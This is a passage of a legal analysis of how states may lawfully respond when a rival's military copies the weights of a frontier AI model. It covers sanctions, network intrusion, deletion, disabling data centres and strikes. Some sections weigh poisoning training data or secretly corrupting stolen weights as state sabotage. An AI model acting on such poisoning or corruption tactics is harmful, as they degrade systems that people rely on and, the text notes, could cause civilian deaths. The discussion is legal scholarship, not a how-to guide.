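He applies this to AUKUS, the defense partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. In April 2023 the partners connected their drones and retrained the drones' AI models in flight. If a foreign intelligence service stole the training data from the shared system, Britain could not clearly call the theft a violation of sovereignty. The three countries could each bring charges or impose sanctions under their own laws, but these separate measures would not be a joint finding that the theft broke international law.

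Kurosaki finds it contradictory that the same governments treat the loss of AI systems as grave. Britain describes its AI computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets". The Biden administration created the first American export control on advanced model weights, with a presumption against export to most destinations. By July 2026, 24 countries had signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration, which commits them to protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". He reads these measures as implicit claims that stealing or poisoning a model is wrongful, and thinks such claims may help move customary law toward pure sovereignty. He says Washington can no longer put off deciding whether to adopt that view, but he does not say it must adopt it.

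The policy is contradictory, but that does not show that the law has changed. An export control restricts what people in a country may send abroad and does not determine what international law forbids foreign governments to take. States have guarded military secrets with severe criminal penalties for centuries, and nobody inferred from this that foreign spying on those secrets was an international wrong. If a state's own valuation of an item were enough to make taking it unlawful, the state could extend its legal protection by adding items to a list.

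The American example is also poor evidence of a settled legal belief, because one administration adopted the export control on weights and the next rescinded it within months, in May 2025. A later administration can still regard weights as vital.

How much a state values a model can matter if the applicable rule already depends on how serious the harm is. Kurosaki mentions a scholar, Chircop, who would find a violation of sovereignty only where an act causes more than trivial harm. Under that test, strict controls on weights are evidence that their loss is serious. But an export control does not establish any of the effects the Tallinn test requires.

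Kurosaki's best argument is that weights differ from the secrets states stole in the past. Personnel records give a spy information about another country's capabilities, while weights are the capability itself. But he goes too far when he says that a state that loses the asset loses the capability, because a developer still has the model after someone copies its weights. Its country has lost exclusive possession, which may matter enormously in a military rivalry, but it loses the same thing when a spy copies the plans of a submarine.

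The United States also seems unlikely to accept the limits that pure sovereignty places on its own intelligence work. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), the White House told security agencies to help American developers resist "malicious distillation attacks". It also told the director of national intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", which it defined to include chips, data and models. Agencies can do some of this using published research and downloadable models, but they would probably not rule out entering foreign networks.

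The United States would also gain less from a strict rule than a weaker country would. The rule's main benefit is a right to take countermeasures, and the United States can already lawfully do a great deal of harm to a foreign company or government. Kurosaki expects a strict rule to become more worthwhile for the United States if Chinese hackers become as capable as American ones, because it would then have more to fear from intrusions. That is possible, but more capable Chinese hackers would also give American agencies more reason to watch Chinese networks closely.

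Washington might find it easier to support a narrow rule that bans copying model weights but doesn't restrict other spying. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, so American agencies would give up little by promising not to steal them. They would give up much more if the promise covered a rival army's private models, which are probably the ones they most want to see.

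## Which responses to a stolen AI model would be lawful

Suppose a military unit of state B has copied the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, from a private developer in state A. A has strong evidence of who did it. The copy is running on 2,000 of the 40,000 chips in a data center in B, and B's army has begun to train it further on its own data. The break-in damaged nothing, and the developer still has the original.

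The unit is an organ of B, so its acts are easy to attribute to B. Whether the copying was a breach depends on one's view of sovereignty, and A's lawyers have to apply the same view to anything A does inside B's network. If A claims that B violated its sovereignty by copying files from A's servers, it cannot treat its own entry into B's servers as harmless.

The table shows the result if A holds the American, German or French view. The American answers are inferences from general statements, and the French ones follow the stricter reading of France's position. All the answers assume no emergency.

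| Response | US view | German view | French view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest and demand for deletion | Lawful, but B probably owes no deletion | Lawful, but B owes no deletion | Lawful, and B owes deletion |
| Sanctions and export restrictions | Lawful if they break no treaty or immunity | Lawful if they break no treaty or immunity | Lawful, and A may also suspend some obligations to B |
| Entering B's network to find the copy | Probably lawful | Lawful if nothing stops working | Lawful only as a countermeasure |
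| Deleting the copy | Uncertain | Unlawful | Arguably lawful as a countermeasure |
| Disabling the data center | Uncertain, and unlawful if coercive or forcible | Unlawful | Lawful only if brief, narrow and non-forcible |
| Physical strike | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

### A protest and a demand for deletion

State A can protest without a legal ground and without publishing its evidence. It should specifically demand that State B delete every copy, including backups and the versions B's army has trained further, name anyone who received the weights, and let someone verify that it has complied. This demand would also satisfy the requirement to call for compliance before taking countermeasures.

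On the French view, B must delete its copy as restitution. On the German view, B may refuse, because copying the model broke no rule. The United States would probably call the theft unacceptable but not a violation of sovereignty, since other countries could then say the same of American spying.

A protest achieves little if B denies everything or falsely says it has deleted the weights. The weights of a large model fit on a few disks, so no inspector could be sure of having found every copy. The demand may also prompt B to make more copies. A government that plans to delete the weights itself therefore has a reason to keep its demand general and not reveal that it knows where they are.

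### Sanctions and export restrictions

A can freeze the property of companies that helped B and stop selling them chips. These measures are retorsion if they violate no treaty or immunity, so international law does not require A to prove the theft first, though A's own law may require some evidence. For example, the US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a license to buy American technology. To add a company, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it threatens American security or foreign policy, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

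In 2026 the United States threatened Chinese AI developers with such measures over distillation rather than stolen weights. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the United States could sanction foreign developers for stealing from American companies (MeriTalk, *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*). The next day he wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if covert distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). CNN quoted the same sentence in September, when American agencies published their advisory on distillation, so it was probably repeating the July threat rather than reporting a new one.

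China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July by accusing the United States of "AI hegemony" and a double standard, and promising "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). After the September advisory, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the talk of distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry.

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have sanctioned any Chinese developer for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List designation for distillation by mid-October. When Reuters asked on 17 November, the Commerce Department only pointed to earlier statements by officials, including Bessent, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

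Six days later the department did list Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, which the agencies had accused (Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*). But its stated reason was the risk that Apex and other firms would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users (Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted chips this way.

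Diplomacy may explain the restraint. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025, but the administration held off on listing them to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026).

#### The October sanctions over Google's secrets

The United States did impose sanctions over a more conventional theft. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January. The department said that his startup, Shanghai Zhisuan, had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The other companies were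 MiraclePlus, a program that funds startups, and three firms linked to it. MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

The Treasury has blocked the firms' property and prohibited all transactions with them except imports of goods (official record in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations*, 2026). According to the law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), this is the second use of the act and the first against Chinese entities.

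The United States could sanction the companies whatever the outcome of Ding's prosecution, because retorsion did not require it to show that China had directed him or broken international law. A judge dismissed the economic espionage charges against Ding, which concerned benefit to a foreign government, and sentenced him to a year in prison for stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

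A government that creates sanctions for stolen technology should expect its rivals to do the same. China called the sanctions "egregious", and a week later its commerce ministry published draft rules on trade secrets. According to Steptoe, the rules would let the ministry bar foreign entities accused of infringing Chinese trade secrets from trading with China or making new investments there, even before any harm had occurred. These measures could also be retorsion if they complied with China's trade obligations.

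#### What sanctions would do about the copy

The American act would apply more readily to stolen weights than to distillation. Just Security calls it a novel question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets, whereas a developer that guards its weights closely has a much more ordinary trade secret claim if they are stolen.

Export restrictions could limit how much B benefits from the weights, because B needs chips to run them. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for some overseas data centers that provide advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Operators already providing it have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, VOA reports. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all such access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation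 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New restrictions might keep B from running many more copies next year, but they would not stop the existing copy, which runs inside B on chips that B already has.

A Just Security article proposes that the United States escalate in stages, from Entity List restrictions to a ban on cloud services and then to a full freeze of the developers' property, with clear conditions for lifting each measure. The law does not require such conditions for retorsion, but they would give B a reason to delete the weights. The article also warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

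If A wants to go further, for example by freezing B's state funds or breaking a trade agreement, it needs a justification. On the French view, A can use countermeasures, subject to WTO procedures where they apply, but on the German view it cannot, because B committed no breach. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is a law that openly relies on countermeasures, but Dias explains that it responds to economic coercion that violates the ban on intervention. Copying weights coerces nobody, so the instrument would not help a European victim unless B also used the model to pressure that victim.

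### Entering B's network to find the copy

A might next enter B's network to learn where the weights are and who has them. On the American and German views, A needs no justification for looking, just as B needed none for copying, though on the German view the entry becomes unlawful if A crashes a system. On the French view, the entry breaches B's sovereignty, so A has to defend it as a countermeasure. A could plausibly do that if it were locating the copies to hold B to a demand to delete them, but not if it spent years reading B's other files.

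A has to show that the network is in B's territory, since a countermeasure against B does not excuse entering a server elsewhere. It also has to confirm that the model it has found is its own, because if B trained the model itself, A would have no stolen weights to delete. Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, but he was describing distillation, which produces a model with its own weights. Similar traces in the answers of B's model would therefore not prove that B had stolen weights. A would need to compare the two models' weights. Further training changes the weights, but engineers could probably still recognize the original.

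### Deleting the copy

Deleting the stolen files would go further than B did, because B only copied them. This is most difficult to justify for a government that holds the German view. On that view, the theft was lawful because it impaired nothing, but deleting a model that B's army is using would stop it from working, which is unlawful without a justification. A could reply that the data center still runs and has lost only one file, but Germany would hardly accept that argument from a state that had deleted a German model.

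The American view is more permissive. The United States could argue that no settled rule forbids deleting a stolen model, so deletion needs no justification. But it accepts that some cyber operations are unlawful even if they fall short of a use of force. Deleting a model from a rival army's systems is more likely to be unlawful than reading that army's email.

#### Restitution or irreversible self-help

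On the French view, B already owes the deletion, so A can argue that it is only carrying out the restitution B has refused. One objection is that countermeasures are supposed to induce B to act, though Dias reads "induce" broadly enough to cover securing compliance directly.

Another objection is that deletion is permanent, while countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible. This seems less serious for model weights than for most data, because the developer still has the original. If a court later decided that B had been entitled to keep its copy, A could in principle arrange for B to receive another.

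That does not work for the version B's army has trained further, which contains B's own work and may exist nowhere else. Altering the weights does not entitle B to keep them, but A would be safer encrypting that version and holding the key, or saving a copy before wiping it. Encryption also fits the purpose of countermeasures better, since A can offer to return B's own data once B has complied. This would closely resemble ransomware, although A would be demanding only what B owed.

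A separate model that B trained on the stolen model's answers is a harder case. Its weights never belonged to A's developer, and deleting it would destroy something B made, even if B made it improperly. Compensation seems a better remedy, though A may find the amount very hard to calculate.

On the strict view of sovereignty, a victim state could defend deleting the stolen weights as restitution if it has demanded their deletion, can identify them and deletes nothing else that it could leave in place. A tribunal might still reject this defence, because no rule clearly lets a victim carry out restitution itself. A state that wrongly identified the thief or the file would be responsible for the damage.

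#### If other copies exist

B can reload the model from a backup within hours, so A would have intruded on B's network only to cause a short delay by deleting the running copy. A countermeasure does not become unlawful simply because it fails, but if A knows there are copies it cannot reach, it can hardly claim that the deletion restores the earlier situation. A would have to defend the deletion as pressure on B, which is difficult if B barely notices it.

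If A can find all the copies, it has a much better argument for deleting them together. If a copy is in a friendly country, A may not need to hack anything, because it can ask the government there to seize the copy. Dias describes how German, Dutch and American authorities worked with Europol to shut down one of the groups that attacked Costa Rica. If the copy is in an unfriendly country that received it without knowing where it came from, A may have no claim against that country. If B has published the weights, nobody can restore the developer's exclusive control, so compensation is the only remedy left.

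#### Corrupting the weights instead

A might prefer to alter the weights secretly so that the model gives wrong answers. This would be more effective than deletion because B would have no reason to load a backup, but it is also much harder to justify. Corrupting the model is not restitution, because B's obligation to A is to remove it. A secret fault also puts no pressure on B to comply.

Altering the model could also be dangerous. If B's army used the altered model to identify targets, a wrong answer might kill civilians. If A deleted the model instead, its users would at least know that they had to do without it.

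### Disabling the data center

A could try to shut down the whole data center with a cyber operation. In France's view this might be a countermeasure, but only 2,000 of the 40,000 chips run the stolen model. The other 95 percent may serve banks, universities or hospitals that had nothing to do with the theft. A would have to show that it could not target the 2,000 chips separately and that nobody depended on the rest for essential services.

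B's data center took no part in the break-in and only runs the model the unit stole, unlike the ransomware servers that Dias thinks Costa Rica might have disabled, which were doing the harm. A can still argue that switching off the data center's chips for a limited time puts pressure on B to delete the weights. A must let the chips run again once B complies.

If A's malware disables the cooling and the chips burn, the operation becomes a use of force, which cannot be justified as a countermeasure. On the German view, A has no justification even for a temporary outage, because the outage causes a loss of function and the theft that prompted it was lawful. The United States could again argue that no settled rule forbids a brief outage, but this argument becomes less convincing the longer the outage lasts and the more people it affects.

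### Sabotage that may need no justification

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen's work suggests that A could sabotage B's AI program without relying on the theft. In *Attacking Big Data*, a Lieber Institute summary of their 2024 chapter, they ask whether the United States could lawfully slow China's AI development by poisoning its training data. They think China's development of AI is very unlikely to justify self-defense, and in most cases they do not regard it as a prohibited intervention that would justify countermeasures.

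They nevertheless conclude that some sabotage could be lawful. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, and think a carefully designed operation below the level of force might not break any other rule. They say they are not advocating such operations. If they are right, A could corrupt the stolen weights, or the data for B's next model, without having to prove who stole what.

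Two cases have been cited as evidence that states use sabotage in peacetime. In 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, Germany destroyed two million tons of war materials in New York harbor. In the early 1980s, the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software, which eventually led to a pipeline disaster. These cases show that sabotage happens, but they are poor precedents for its legality because both caused great physical destruction, which would probably count as force today.

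The objection from sovereignty is stronger. Corn and Jensen compare sabotage with espionage, which international law also does not prohibit in itself. But sabotage is meant to impair a system, whereas a spy can copy data without impairing anything, so governments that accept an effects threshold have a reason to treat the two differently. The summary names non-intervention as the primary restraint below the level of force and does not consider whether sabotage would violate a separate rule of sovereignty. That fits the American view, but Germany would consider whether the operation impaired a system's function, and France would object to the entry itself.

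Leaving poisoned data on a public website for B to collect would weaken the French objection more than the German one, because the German objection rests more on the harm in B, which would be the same.

Corn and Jensen take seriously the objection that poisoning a stolen model would violate the rule of non-intervention. They say poisoning could be coercive if the United States intended to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, and that this depends partly on where the data came from and how far development had progressed. A state's technology policy seems to be its own to decide. If A sabotages B's whole program so that B can never build a frontier model, the United Kingdom's broad view of coercion would probably cover it, because A has done more than make B's choice harder to carry out.

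Deleting only the stolen weights is easier to defend against this objection because B remains free to build its own model. Even if the deletion violates sovereignty, it is probably not a prohibited intervention.

### Whether a dangerous model creates a grave peril

So far the model's abilities have mattered only for its value. If the developer knows that, without its safeguards, the model can guide a small group through making a biological weapon, A could argue that B's possession of it is a grave and imminent peril. If that argument succeeds, the plea of necessity could excuse A for deleting B's copy even on the German view, since the plea does not depend on whether the theft was unlawful.

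A has an unusual advantage in proving this because its developer has the same model and can test it with the safeguards removed. A can therefore show quite precisely what the copy can do. It would be sensible to have outside experts repeat the tests, because a government that wants to delete a rival's copy benefits from alarming results.

But the tests would not show how much danger the theft added. According to Just Security, Chinese models have lagged behind the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. If B were equally far behind, A would be claiming a grave peril from abilities that B would soon have without the theft. Seven months could still matter if A needed them to repair software flaws or prepare vaccines, but A would have to explain how it would use the time.

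Evidence of what B intends to do with the model matters even more. An army that keeps dangerous weights under guard creates a risk, as it would with dangerous pathogens, but possession alone does not make the peril imminent. A's case would be much stronger if it had intercepted an order to publish the weights or give them to an armed group. Just Security warns that openly released models without their original safeguards could help people who want to develop chemical or biological weapons.

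A would then have to show that deletion would avert the harm and that no lawful measure would. In perhaps the clearest case, B has a single copy, plans to give it to a militia on Friday and ignores A's demands, so A deletes the copy on Thursday. If B has a backup that A cannot reach, the plea probably fails, because B can still give the militia the backup.

B could also argue that A helped to create the peril by letting a company build a model that A now considers a grave danger and protect it with security that one military unit could defeat. This would count against A if its government knew what the model could do and had the power to require better protection. B might add that A still has the original. A could answer that the original has safeguards and that nobody plans to give it to a militia, but this answer is good only if A can prove both points.

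### A physical strike

A could lawfully bomb the data center only if it had suffered an armed attack or faced an imminent one. The theft was not an armed attack, even under the broader American definition, and A's view of sovereignty doesn't change that.

A would have to prove that B had decided to attack and that A was about to lose its chance to defend itself. Useful evidence would include an order to attack, a list of targets, or malware that the model had written and B had placed in A's power grid with instructions to set it off. Evidence that the model was running would prove little, since B's army could be using it to translate documents or studying its design. Germany and France, which take a narrow view of imminence, would be hard to persuade.

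If B were already using the model to shut down A's hospitals and people were dying, A could probably invoke self-defense. Its right would come from those attacks, so A would have the same right if B had built the model itself. A would still need to show that cutting off the attack or disabling the chips by cyber means would not be enough.

The Security Council condemned Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor, an example that supporters of preventive force might use to argue that waiting for such proof is too dangerous. A reactor is also much easier to destroy than a set of weights, because B could send the weights to another building before the aircraft arrived.

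A strike would make more military sense if B had only one data center able to run the model, because the strike would destroy scarce chips. A would still need evidence of a coming attack and would have to consider the people working in the building and everyone who relies on the other 38,000 chips.
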